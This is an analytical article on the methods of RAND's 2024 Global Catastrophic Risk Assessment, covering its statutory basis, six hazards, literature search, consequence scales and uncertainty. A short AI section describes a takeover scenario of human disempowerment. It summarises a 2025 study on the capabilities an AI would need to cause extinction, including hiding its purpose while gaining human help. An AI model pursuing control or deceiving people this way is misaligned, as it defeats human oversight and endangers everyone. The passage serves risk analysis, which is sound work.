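# The Methods of RAND's 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment, Led by Henry H. Willis

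## The law behind the assessment and the six hazards it covers

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events severe enough to harm or set back human civilization worldwide. In December 2022 the United States Congress passed a law requiring the federal government to assess it. RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, carried out an assessment at the government's request and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). The report covers six hazards: supervolcanoes, impacts by asteroids and comets, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, nuclear war, and artificial intelligence (AI). For each hazard, it describes how a catastrophe could come about, what the effects could be, how good the evidence is and what governments could do about it. The main finding, according to the RAND newsletter item that announced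 the report, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), is that global catastrophic risk has been increasing in recent years and will probably increase further over the coming decade.

The Science and Technology Directorate of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sponsored the research. The directorate and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads federal disaster response, requested it from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research center that RAND operates for DHS under contract. The 19 authors note that their results do not necessarily reflect DHS's opinion or policy.

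Henry H. Willis, the first author, led the project with Anu Narayanan. According to his RAND profile, he has a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon and has worked largely on risk analysis for homeland security. He is now associate director for biosecurity research at RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology. He was also first author of the 2018 methodology for the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization, an earlier risk assessment that the 2024 team cites on which features of a risk people care about. Small teams of specialists covered one hazard each, and Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop were responsible for AI.

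### What Congress required

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the assessment. When the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved an earlier version, its leaders, Rob Portman and Gary Peters, said they wanted the government better prepared for high-consequence events "regardless of their low probability". The enacted law, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and FEMA's administrator responsible for the assessment. They must coordinate it with senior officials across the government, including the President's national security adviser and officials from NASA and the Geological Survey. The Secretary then reports to four congressional committees. The first report was due by December 23, 2023, about ten months before RAND's appeared, and another is due every ten years.

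Congress listed what each report must contain. Five of the items bear directly on method:

- expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences
- expert-informed analyses of the most concerning specific threats, with separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences "where reasonably feasible and credible"
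- a comprehensive list of potential threats, including those of very low likelihood
- an explanation of whatever limits the assessment, both cumulatively and for particular threats, and of how to overcome those limits
- a forecast of whether and why the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, in both qualitative and quantitative terms.

Congress applied the condition "where reasonably feasible and credible" to the estimates for individual threats but not to the cumulative 30-year estimate. On a plain reading, the Secretary therefore has to provide the cumulative estimate, even if it is rough.

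Willis and colleagues list six activities they undertook in response to the Act, and most of the list follows the statute closely. They promise estimates for each hazard where feasible and credible, a ten-year outlook, and an account of what limits a cumulative assessment. The list omits the Act's cumulative estimate and its comprehensive inventory of threats. Instead of the inventory, they set out to identify scenarios, including very unlikely ones, within the hazards they had been given. These omissions don't put RAND in breach of the law, because the duty falls on the Secretary and RAND was only supporting the work. But the wording of the Act cannot by itself justify leaving out a total, so any justification has to come from the team's own arguments about evidence and probability.

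The assessment was also meant to inform planning. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to add to each federal interagency operational plan a strategy for keeping civilians alive and safe after a catastrophe, and FEMA must test that strategy in an exercise within a year. Planners must assume that critical infrastructure is down at several levels, that state and local governments are largely inoperable and that the military can do little to help. They therefore need to know what would break and in what order, not just how likely a catastrophe is.

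### From the Act's examples to six chapters

Congress named six kinds of threat in the Act's definitions and again when it told the Secretary which experts to consult. The chapters of RAND's report follow that list, with some adjustments.

| Threat named in the Act | Chapter in the report | Team | RAND's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | Supervolcanoes | Emmi Yonekura, Tom LaTourrette, Dahlia Anne Goldfeld | Rare natural process |
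| Asteroid and comet impacts | Asteroid or comet impact | Jan Osburg | Rare natural process |
| Severe global pandemics | Severe pandemics, including engineered ones | Daniel M. Gerstein, Bianca Espinosa | Long-standing human process, now changing |
| Sudden and severe changes to the climate | Rapid and severe climate change | Benjamin Lee Preston, Kristin Van Abel | Long-standing human process, now changing |
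| Nuclear war | Nuclear war | Edward Geist, Alvin Moon | Long-standing human process, now changing |
| Threats from emerging technologies | Artificial intelligence | Nidhi Kalra, Emily Lathrop | Novel human process |

The last column groups the hazards by where the evidence about them comes from. Supervolcanoes and large impacts did catastrophic damage in the distant past and left geological traces. People have lived with pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons for decades or centuries, although each of these hazards is changing. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no record to learn from.

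The category "emerging technologies" needed interpreting. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* defines it in a footnote as AI and advances in synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for new purposes. AI received its own chapter, while synthetic biology went into the chapter on pandemics. Including AI is easy to defend, because Portman and Peters had named it when they promoted the bill. But they spoke of AI "and other emerging technologies", and the statute doesn't limit the category to two technologies. RAND also may not have made this choice alone, since DHS and FEMA had asked for a focus on AI, according to the report's preface.

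Putting synthetic biology under pandemics makes sense if hazards are classified by the harm they cause. An engineered pathogen would kill through an outbreak, and vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance help whatever its origin. But the heading then covers risks for which the evidence differs greatly. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* reports strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase and little evidence for judging the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. The summary table puts natural and intentional pandemics in one row, though a chart in the final chapter separates them. An engineered organism that ruined harvests without infecting anyone would have no obvious place in the report.

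AI raises a different classification problem because much of the danger described in Kalra and Lathrop's chapter comes from AI making other catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war and pandemics. An attack with a pathogen designed with the help of AI therefore belongs in two chapters. This overlap matters little when describing the risks, but anyone adding the six risks together to get the total Congress asked for would have to avoid counting such an attack twice.

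The climate chapter departs less obviously from the Act, in both the cause and the speed of the changes it covers. Congress wrote of "sudden" changes to the climate and did not mention their cause. RAND's definition covers only human-induced change, largely from past and future greenhouse gas emissions, and much of that change is gradual.

The report says that the Act "narrowly identified" the six threats. This overstates the constraint, since the statute presents them as examples and also calls for a comprehensive list. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that society has already faced other global catastrophic or existential risks and that more could emerge at any time, so governments need to keep scanning for them. To illustrate how one might manage a risk, they use severe solar storms that damage electric grids, a hazard outside the six that has no chapter of its own.

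Individual chapters also exclude some events. The supervolcano chapter focuses on eruptions that produce at least about 1,000 cubic kilometers of deposits. It leaves out large igneous provinces, outpourings of more than a million cubic kilometers, because these can last for hundreds of thousands of years or longer. Its main analysis also excludes eruptions one step lower on the explosivity scale, although they occur once or twice every thousand years and would disrupt at least a whole region. The finding that global catastrophic risk is increasing therefore applies to the six hazards as the chapters define them.

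### What counts as catastrophic and what counts as existential

Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events or incidents serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. It defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Extinction is a fairly clear test, but the definition of catastrophic risk gives no numerical threshold, and "significantly" is open to wide interpretation.

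To interpret what the Act leaves open, Willis and his colleagues use another of its terms, "catastrophic incident". This means a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to things such as infrastructure, the economy, national morale or government functions "in an area". The breadth of the list supports their decision to consider ecosystems, social stability and human capabilities as well as deaths. The term is a weaker guide to scale, because Congress uses it for domestic disaster planning and it could cover a hurricane.

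Philosophers usually define existential risk more broadly than the Act does. Nick Bostrom, whose work helped to start the academic field, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severe the outcome is. He called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, which excludes thinning of the ozone layer, a global but endurable harm, and a genocide, which is terminal for its victims but local. An existential risk would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second case includes outcomes in which people survive, for example under a misguided world government or a badly programmed superintelligence. Toby Ord's similar definition in *The Precipice* covers anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, including a collapse from which survivors could never rebuild and a totalitarian regime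 that locks in its rule over the whole world.

Under the Act, these survivable outcomes are not existential risks. They can still be global catastrophic risks, so the narrower definition changes their rank without excluding them from the assessment. For example, the AI chapter raises the possibility that people lose control over the decisions that shape their lives. Bostrom and Ord would class a permanent loss of control with extinction, but under the Act it would belong with disasters from which humanity recovers. An "existential risk" figure from the philosophical literature may therefore not measure the same thing as a figure for extinction.

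The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment does not use the Act's definition throughout. At one point it describes existential risk as a permanent and unrecoverable end of human potential, which is close to Bostrom's definition. It also notes that extinction is not clear-cut, because some researchers count a population below 5,000 as extinct and people disagree about whether humanity would continue if its members uploaded their minds to computers. It therefore takes "existential risk" to involve well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths. This is a reasonable way to accommodate several ethical views, though it goes further than the Act, which mentions only extinction.

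A paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage, with harm on a global scale from which humanity can be expected to recover. Willis and colleagues point out that events have passed this threshold repeatedly, including the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 and several wars and famines. Cancer kills about 10 million people every year, and cardiovascular disease kills more than 20 million. Since the definition doesn't seem intended to cover heart disease, they infer that it must refer to new events with a sudden onset.

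The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment finds this threshold too narrow for two reasons. The threshold would exclude harm that builds up gradually, such as the environmental and social damage from climate change. It also counts only deaths and money, so it could miss a disaster that killed relatively few people but wrecked governments or the quality of life. The second objection is stronger because it follows directly from the wording. The first depends on the report's own inference, since the passage it quotes sets no time limit and a slow process that killed 10 million people would meet the threshold as written.

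They kept the threshold anyway and used it alongside other measures. It is still useful as a floor. The report sorts deaths into broad bands, and the threshold falls roughly where "millions or fewer" gives way to "tens of millions". A hazard can also count as catastrophic for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

Civilization collapse connects the two statutory categories. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* acknowledges that scholars dispute the term, and defines it as a relatively rapid process of social and political breakdown that causes a significant loss of stability, usually with large-scale death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. Collapse can result from a catastrophe and can also be a step toward extinction. A collapsed society might be unable to deflect an asteroid that it could have deflected before, or its survivors might be left with nuclear materials or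 dangerous pathogens. Bostrom and Ord have both argued that humanity could recover from a collapse, but the assessment describes recovery as poorly understood. It is therefore hard to say in advance which catastrophes are existential, because that may depend on what happens decades after the initial event.

Although the collapse must by definition be rapid, its causes can be slow. An asteroid could bring catastrophe almost at once, whereas *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* suggests that the steady integration of AI into critical infrastructure might do so through a long accumulation of smaller harms. The report explicitly counts such slow, widespread harm as global catastrophic risk. This is a broad reading of the Act, whose phrase "events or incidents" fits an asteroid better than a gradual process. But the report probably needed that reading, because some of the most important dangers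 in its climate and AI chapters have no single moment when the catastrophe begins.

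## How the team gathered evidence and described each risk

Willis and colleagues based their six hazard chapters on a review of unclassified, nonsensitive literature, the only source of evidence listed in their methods section. An appendix describes the literature search.

### The literature search

The team searched for evidence on September 11, 2023. For academic work, they used three indexes of journal articles (Web of Science, Scopus and Academic Search Complete) and an index of preprints, which are papers not yet peer-reviewed. For government and think-tank documents, they used two policy libraries and a Google search of .gov websites. They meant to include only peer-reviewed articles in English published since January 2013, although preprints and most government documents don't meet that description.

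To appear in the academic results, a paper had to match three sets of terms:

- assessing or managing risk, or a phrase such as "existential threat"
- global catastrophe, with terms ranging from "doomsday scenario" to "nuclear winter"
- at least one of the six hazards.

In Web of Science, the hazard terms alone matched about 1.65 million records, but only 625 matched all three sets of search terms and fell within the limits on date, language and type of article.

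| Hazard | Web of Science | Scopus | Academic Search Complete | Preprint index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 108 | 99 | 29 | 5 |
| Nuclear war | 114 | 112 | 30 | 6 |
| Asteroids and comets | 178 | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| Supervolcanoes | 16 | 10 | 2 | not given |
| Climate change | 251 | 195 | 21 | 4 |
| AI | 88 | 63 | 21 | 16 |
| Any of the six | 625 | 464 | 309 | 27 |

The six hazard counts for Academic Search Complete add up to 112, but the total given for the database is 309. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a paper can match several hazards, so the counts can add up to more than the total but not less. The preprint table has two question marks in place of the supervolcano count. The printed search terms also include "morality" in a list where the team surely meant "mortality", so a search using them would look for "mass morality" and could miss papers on mass mortality.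 These errors probably changed little, because the chapter teams worked from the papers and not the counts, but nobody could reproduce the search exactly from the appendix.

After removing duplicates, Willis and colleagues sorted the records by hazard and sent each chapter team a spreadsheet to review. The appendix describes how the team found candidate papers, but it omits details that systematic reviews normally include: the rules for including a study, the number of studies kept and some grading of their quality. Readers therefore can't tell why a particular paper shaped a conclusion. The chapters also cite many works that the search could not have found. The AI chapter, for example, uses a 1989 paper on computer worms and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed in November 2023. Adding such sources was sensible, but it means the search results are not a full record of the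 evidence the team used.

The search would miss a study of harvests after a nuclear war if the abstract never mentioned assessing or managing a risk. Using only unclassified sources lets anyone check them, but it excludes intelligence about nuclear forces and biological weapons programs. That limit hardly matters for volcanoes. This kind of review probably works least well for AI. Much AI research appears outside journals, which may be why AI accounts for 16 of the 27 preprints, and developers keep many of their test results private. The search also took place 13 months before publication, a long time in AI research.

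### Expert input without an elicitation

Congress had asked for expert estimates of risk. The team drew on its own expertise and that of a group of advisers and two peer reviewers. It did not run a structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probability judgements from experts when there is too little data to calculate the probabilities.

The chapter authors had the most influence, and some drew on their own earlier work. Daniel Gerstein, for instance, cites his game-theory analysis of why terrorists have seldom used biological weapons. He concluded that an attack would probably endanger the attackers' own cause. His view is informed, but other specialists may disagree, and an expert elicitation would have measured any disagreement.

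Willis and colleagues thank five people for advice on analyzing and managing global and emerging risks: Alfred Bender and Mark Fleming of DHS, Stuart Evenhaugen of the Department of Health and Human Services, Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School and DHS, and Jason Matheny of RAND. They also thank Thomas Atkin for insights on catastrophe planning, and officials from DHS and FEMA for advice on answering the federal government's most pressing questions about these threats. They do not say what any of these people advised.

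The peer reviewers were Debra Knopman and Baruch Fischhoff. Fischhoff helped found the study of how people perceive risk, and the report's format is based partly on his research. He was well placed to check how the team had used that research, but perhaps less likely to question whether it was the right research to use.

The team didn't conduct an expert elicitation, so some of the assessment's projections are the authors' own judgements. In the pandemic chapter, Gerstein and Bianca Espinosa estimate that human activity could make natural pandemics two to four times as frequent through 2100. They base this loosely on the trend of the past century, and they don't give a calculation or say how confident they are in the range.

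### A common format for six hazards

Each chapter covers the same topics. It starts with pathways, the ways natural and human processes could combine to cause a catastrophe. It then describes the consequences, uncertainties and timing, how the risk might change over the next decade, and what people have done or could do about it.

The supervolcano chapter, for example, describes how pressure builds in a magma chamber until the rock above it fails. Near the eruption, fast-moving flows of hot gas and rock destroy everything in their path, and ash can ruin crops over a much larger area. Sulfur dioxide reaches the stratosphere and forms droplets that reflect sunlight, which cools the planet for up to three years and reduces harvests. The authors know of no credible way to prevent an eruption, so the practical options are monitoring, warnings, evacuation and plans to replace lost resources.

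Drawing on work by the risk analyst M. Granger Morgan, Willis and colleagues sort possible actions into four types: making the event less likely, disrupting the mechanism that causes harm, reducing the severity of the effects, and improving response and recovery. For AI, they mark response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. This is hard to accept, because the same chapter describes attacks on AI systems that could cause widespread power outages, and restoring power takes much the same planning whatever the cause.

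Consequences fall into four categories, which the team defined as follows.

| Category | What it covers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Deaths within a few years, as an order of magnitude | Millions or fewer; tens of millions; hundreds of millions; billions or more |
| Ecosystem instability | Disruption to the natural environment and to the ecosystem functions people depend on | Less-than-significant degradation; significant degradation; shift to a fundamentally different equilibrium; destruction |
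| Societal instability | Disruption to economic and governance systems | Economic losses of varying extents; governance failures of varying degrees |
| Reduced human capability | Loss of well-being in areas such as bodily health, social ties and control over one's environment | Less-than-significant loss of some capabilities; significant loss of some; complete loss of all |

Every category except mortality also has scales for geographic extent (regional or less, continental, hemispheric or global) and for duration (months or years, decades, or centuries and more).

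Only the mortality scale has numbers. The scale for societal instability has no steps, so two analysts could rate the same economic collapse quite differently. The idea of human capability comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and Willis and colleagues call it the hardest category to define. They chose not to measure it precisely so that readers with different ideas of human well-being could all use the category.

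The team also decided to focus on direct effects, while acknowledging that indirect ones matter. This focus makes the chapters manageable, but it can leave out most of the harm. According to the report's summary, a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly.

The categories come from research on how people judge risks. Paul Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people respond to more than the expected number of deaths. A hazard seems worse if it inspires dread, for example because it is uncontrollable or could kill many people at once, and unfamiliarity matters too. Later researchers, including Willis, extended the list of relevant features. He was first author of a study on ranking ecological risks, which used features such as damage to ecosystems, how long it lasts and the loss of services that nature provides to people. His 2018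 work for DHS covered economic damage and disruption to infrastructure and government. The categories for ecosystems and society clearly come from these lists, and so does the attention to timing and uncertainty.

In the risk-ranking research, groups of people read summaries in a common format, discussed them and used them to rank the hazards. The 2024 team wrote the summaries but did not convene anyone to rank the hazards. Congress and federal planners therefore have material for setting priorities but no evidence of how informed people would weigh, say, the collapse of governments against the loss of ecosystems.

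### Storylines and the comparison of cases

A storyline is a causal account of how an event could unfold and what would follow, without first assigning it a probability. Willis and colleagues take the term from the scientific literature and use it to describe their chapters' focus on processes and consequences. Storylines are useful mainly because they separate the links in a causal chain. In the supervolcano storyline, geologists understand the eruption and its regional effects fairly well, but the global effects are less certain. Planners can then see where more research would help and where an intervention might interrupt the chain.

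The team compares the six storylines as case studies, using "structured, focused comparison", a method from political science. Researchers ask the same questions of every case and concentrate on the aspects that matter for their purpose. They usually apply the method to past events, such as wars or diplomatic crises, where they can check an explanation against the outcome. Most of the catastrophes in the RAND report have never happened, so the team can't use the method to test whether a storyline is right, but can use it to show how the hazards differ in their mechanisms and in the quality of the evidence.

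The chapters also follow the common structure unevenly. The asteroid chapter has separate headings for mortality, ecosystem instability and societal instability. The pandemic chapter is organized largely by cause, and much of the AI chapter by the kind of catastrophe that AI might worsen. Willis and colleagues say that the chapters depart from the shared structure at times to convey what is particular to each hazard. Readers therefore won't find matching entries if they want to compare ecosystem damage from a pandemic with that from an asteroid.

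### Asteroid scenarios with probabilities attached

Some chapters add numbers to their storylines. The most detailed numbers are in the asteroid chapter, where Willis and colleagues chart how many people two hypothetical impacts would affect. The charts come from a planetary defense exercise and a separate risk assessment, not from new modeling by RAND.

The first asteroid is about 60 meters across and explodes near a medium-sized U.S. city with the energy of an 11-megaton nuclear weapon. It would probably kill tens of thousands of people, and the chart's scale goes up to 700,000 injured or dead. The second is about 700 meters across and hits northwest Africa, causing millions of immediate casualties. Cascading hazards would cause more harm, and the scale of this chart goes up to 20 million people affected.

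In both cases the result is a probability distribution, because nobody knows the asteroid's exact size, composition or point of impact, and the models of blast and heat are imperfect. But these probabilities assume that the impact happens. The chance that an asteroid of a given size affects some number of people, N, in a given year is approximately

P(impact this year) × P(N people affected, given an impact).

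The charts give only the second term. A bar at 20 percent would mean that one in five such impacts affects that many people, not that such a disaster has a one-in-five chance of happening. The first term comes from estimates of how often objects of each size hit Earth.

The most careful calculations concern the less severe end of the hazard, and neither scenario is clearly a global catastrophe. The 60-meter asteroid would kill far fewer than 10 million people, one of the team's thresholds, and the 700-meter one might or might not kill that many. According to the chapter, only objects more than about a kilometer across could directly cause catastrophic economic and infrastructure disruption. The chapter gives no casualty distribution for an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which was about 10 kilometers across, and states only that it would lead to human extinction unless people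 had prepared well in advance.

### Pandemic scenarios that only illustrate scale

Gerstein and Espinosa use simpler arithmetic. They start from about 770 million reported cases of COVID-19 and 7 million deaths by September 2023. Doubling the share of cases that end in death, to about 2 percent, gives roughly 15 million deaths. They then imagine a much worse disease that infects a quarter of the world's 8 billion people and kills a tenth of those infected:

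8 billion × 0.25 × 0.10 = 200 million deaths.

Two hundred million deaths would be 20 times the 10-million threshold for a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues judge that the disease would cause significant social disruption but probably not threaten human existence, because 97.5 percent of people would survive the disease itself.

The chapter assigns no probability to this scenario and does not explain why it assumes that a quarter of people are infected and a tenth of those die. More than a quarter could be infected. Reported cases of COVID-19 came to about 10 percent of the world's population, but testing missed a great many infections. According to a source the chapter quotes, chickenpox can infect more than 95 percent of a population. At a 95 percent infection rate and the same 10 percent death rate, 760 million people would die. The conclusion about extinction still holds, at least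 for deaths from the disease, but it is less secure if the pandemic also led to famine or the collapse of governments, which the calculation leaves out.

A second calculation uses the plague of Justinian, during which the population of the affected areas fell by 20 to 25 percent between 541 and 544. The same proportion of the 10 billion people expected in 2050 would be 2 to 2.5 billion deaths, though the team cautions that public health and medicine are far better now. Both calculations help a planner think about hospitals, food and burial, but they don't estimate how likely such a pandemic is.

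### AI pathways and RAND's later extinction study

The AI chapter relies less on numbers and more on explaining how harm could occur. Kalra and Lathrop describe two main ways AI could make a catastrophe more likely. People could use it to cause harm deliberately, or it could influence important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. They examine how these could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, and the disruption of economies, governments and infrastructure. For example, a faulty warning system might convince a leader that a nuclear attack had begun and prompt retaliation. They consider this kind of inadvertent escalation much more likely than an AI system setting off a weapon by itself, but do not estimate the probability of either.

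Their last pathway is human disempowerment, in which highly capable AI systems take control and people cannot get it back. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood over a century unknowable and find no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years. They based that judgement on the much weaker AI systems of 2023 and early 2024. They also ask what such a system would have to do to cause a catastrophe but don't answer the question, so their scenario doesn't describe the consequences.

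RAND took up a version of that question in 2025, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Lathrop and Moon had both worked on the 2024 assessment. That assessment mostly reasoned from a hazard to its effects, while the new study started from extinction and worked backward to what an AI system would need to cause it. The three researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate warming of the climate. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they found extinction would be very hard to bring about but could not rule it out. An AI system would have to aim at extinction, control key physical systems, win human help while hiding its purpose, and be able to keep running without people. This method doesn't produce a probability either, but it identifies specific capabilities for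 governments to watch for, which the 2024 chapter mostly does not.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise public awareness of these risks, disputed the conclusion. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it argued that an AI system that had already taken control could order some people to kill others and would have no need to hurry. If so, gaining control is the harder step, and a study of the technical means of killing everyone examines the easier one. The objection assumes that control would be complete and lasting, which is the part of the storyline with the least evidence. But it exposes a weakness of working backward from an outcome: the list of requirements depends on which routes the researchers thought to examine.

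## How the report treats uncertainty and rare extreme events

The evidence in RAND's six hazard chapters ranges from layers of volcanic rock to speculation about AI systems that don't exist yet. Willis and colleagues therefore describe both how likely each hazard is and how well people understand it. They give usable probabilities for only some hazards, and these are often probabilities of the event rather than of the catastrophe that might follow.

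### Deep uncertainty and confidence

The team defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which people can, at best, estimate probabilities imprecisely and understand the effects of their actions imperfectly. Recognized ignorance is a more severe condition in which people can't even identify the possible outcomes. A planner thinking about nuclear war knows roughly what could happen but can't reliably estimate how likely it is. The AI chapter is closer to recognized ignorance when it refers to "many undefined pathways" to catastrophe.

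That chapter also uses a second definition, in which uncertainty is deep when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how a system works, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. A risk can therefore be deeply uncertain because people disagree about values, which more research wouldn't settle. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, by Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, quotes almost the same wording from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Robert Lempert also worked on the RAND assessment.

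Willis and his colleagues use ratings of high, medium or low confidence to judge how well people understand a process. They apply these ratings to a diagram that links a hazard to four possible effects (no catastrophe, catastrophe, civilization collapse and extinction) and then links each effect to recovery or no recovery. They have high confidence that humanity would recover from a noncatastrophic event and would never recover from extinction, but both statements are close to true by definition. They have medium confidence about recovery from a catastrophe because there are some historical examples. Their confidence is low for every other link, including whether a hazard would cause a collapse and whether a collapsed civilization would recover.

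Low confidence in an estimate means that the current understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low. For example, someone could be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but have low confidence in a 50 percent estimate for nuclear war this century because the evidence is poor. Low confidence in one outcome also does not justify high confidence in the opposite one.

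Lempert and colleagues recount that IPCC guidance from 2000 tied confidence to probability, equating "very low confidence" with a probability of 0 to 5 percent and "medium confidence" with 33 to 67 percent. Readers could therefore rightly treat a low-confidence claim as unlikely. The RAND team sensibly separates the two, since there is so little evidence on these hazards, but gives no rule for assigning confidence levels. The IPCC guidance at least told authors to consider the amount of evidence and the level of expert agreement. In the supervolcano chapter, the RAND team assigns "moderate" confidence to an estimate of ecosystem damage despite "sparse peer-reviewed research", so it is hard to know what would count as low.

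### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Risk analysts usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, as in the roll of a die, and studying the die won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded, and a few hundred rolls would reduce it.

Willis and colleagues nearly reverse the usual meanings of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. They define aleatory uncertainty as involving things that are known or knowable in principle, and epistemic uncertainty as involving things that are "both unknown and not knowable". Their example of aleatory uncertainty is the chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth, which astronomers can estimate by observing orbits. Most analysts would call this uncertainty epistemic, because observation reduces it.

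More charitably, the team may have meant to separate uncertainty that probabilities can describe from uncertainty that they can't. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction between "risk" and "uncertainty". But the definition still conflicts with the team's claim that research can sometimes turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty, because research can do that only if what was uncertain was knowable.

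The asteroid chapter uses "epistemic" in the standard way, to mean that astronomers lack the information to predict an impact's effects precisely, and it recommends better observation as the remedy. The nuclear chapter describes the uncertainty about nuclear war as both aleatory and epistemic without explaining which meanings of those terms apply.

The mistake makes the advice harder to follow, though it doesn't change any of the assessment's figures, since none of them depend on these labels. The final chapter attributes the lack of reliable estimates for four of the six hazards to "irreducible deep uncertainty", while the recommendations include research to reduce uncertainty. A government deciding what research to fund needs to know which uncertainties research could reduce.

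### How often supervolcanoes erupt

The supervolcano chapter gives the assessment's fullest estimate of how often a rare event occurs. No supereruption has occurred in recorded history, and the most recent one geologists have identified, at Taupō in New Zealand, happened about 26,500 years ago. Researchers therefore estimate the return period, the average time between supereruptions, from physical traces.

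Most estimates of how often supereruptions occur use deposits in rock. Erosion and burial destroy some deposits, so a simple count makes supereruptions look rarer than they are. Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer estimated a return period of between 45,000 and 714,000 years, and Loughlin and colleagues estimated 133,350 years. As researchers improved their corrections for missing deposits, the estimates became shorter. Rougier and colleagues estimated 17,000 years (95 percent confidence interval 5,200 to 48,000).

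Jiamei Lin and colleagues instead looked for matching sulfur layers in ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica, since large eruptions can spread sulfur across both hemispheres. For the period between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago, they found Taupō and two larger eruptions that geologists have not identified in rock. They calculated a return period of 14,300 years. Since this is close to Rougier's figure, the RAND team settled on about 15,000 years.

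The annual probability is then 1/15,000, or 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. Congress asked about the next 30 years. If supereruptions happen independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − e^(−30/T),

where T is the return period in years. For T = 15,000, this gives 0.2 percent, or about 1 in 500. The same formula gives these results for the other estimates:

| Estimate | Return period (years) | Chance over 30 years |
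|---|---|---|
| Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, longest | 714,000 | 0.004% |
| Loughlin and colleagues | 133,350 | 0.02% |
| Rougier and colleagues, longest in the interval | 48,000 | 0.06% |
| Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, shortest | 45,000 | 0.07% |
| Rougier and colleagues, central | 17,000 | 0.18% |
| RAND's chosen figure | about 15,000 | 0.20% |
| Lin and colleagues | 14,300 | 0.21% |
| Rougier and colleagues, shortest in the interval | 5,200 | 0.58% |

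The central estimates differ by a factor of about 50, but the older ones deserve less weight because their corrections for lost deposits were worse. Rougier's interval is a better guide to the remaining uncertainty than this spread, and it still covers a ninefold range.

The agreement between the two newest estimates is weaker support than it appears, because Lin's estimate rests on three eruptions in about 51,000 years. If such eruptions occur at random, the 95 percent interval for the return period is roughly 6,000 to 82,000 years. Sulfur is also an imperfect guide to an eruption's size. Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai in 2022 was not far below Mount Pinatubo in 1991 on the explosivity scale, but it released only about 2 percent as much sulfur. The two unidentified eruptions may therefore have been rich in sulfur and smaller than Lin's team inferred. This matters less for a study of global catastrophe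 than for geology, because sulfur causes most of the worldwide cooling.

Willis and his colleagues also describe the 15,000-year figure inconsistently. They call it the best estimate in the chapter's main text, an approximate minimum in an overview table and a lower bound in the chapter's summary. "Best estimate" is the defensible description. If 15,000 years were a minimum, 0.2 percent would be the highest reasonable probability, but Lin's estimate is shorter, and Rougier's interval extends down to 5,200 years, which nearly triples the probability.

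The result also depends on which eruption sizes the chapter includes. Its main analysis excludes eruptions of the next size down, which occur once or twice per thousand years and so have a 3 to 6 percent chance of occurring over 30 years. A planner is far more likely to face one of these than a larger eruption, though it would probably do less harm.

### How many people a supereruption would kill

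The estimate of 0.2 percent covers any supereruption, regardless of its location or effects. The chapter estimates tens of thousands to tens of millions of deaths in the short term, with moderate confidence. For the longer term, it estimates "hundreds of millions to billions", mostly from the loss of food, with low confidence. Most of the available figures are speculative and come from sources such as a news website quoting a scientist, or from rough rules about damage to farming.

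The physical effects are better studied but still vary widely. A supereruption might put between 10¹² and 10¹³ kilograms of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. Its latitude could determine whether it cools one hemisphere or both. One modeling study found that plant growth could fall by half in the first two years. How many people would then starve depends on food stocks, trade and government action, which climate models don't cover.

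As with asteroids, the full risk is the chance of the event times the chance of a global catastrophe if it happens. The chapter doesn't estimate the second probability, but as an illustration, a value between 10 and 100 percent would make the 30-year risk between 0.02 and 0.2 percent. The final chapter nevertheless groups supervolcanoes with asteroids as hazards whose outcomes scientists understand well enough to judge a catastrophe very unlikely. The low probability of an eruption supports that judgement, but the low confidence in the long-term death toll doesn't fit the claim that the outcomes are well understood.

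### How the assessment states the other likelihoods

The likelihoods for the other five hazards refer to different kinds of event and different periods. The last column of the table below uses the same formula as before wherever the team gives a rate.

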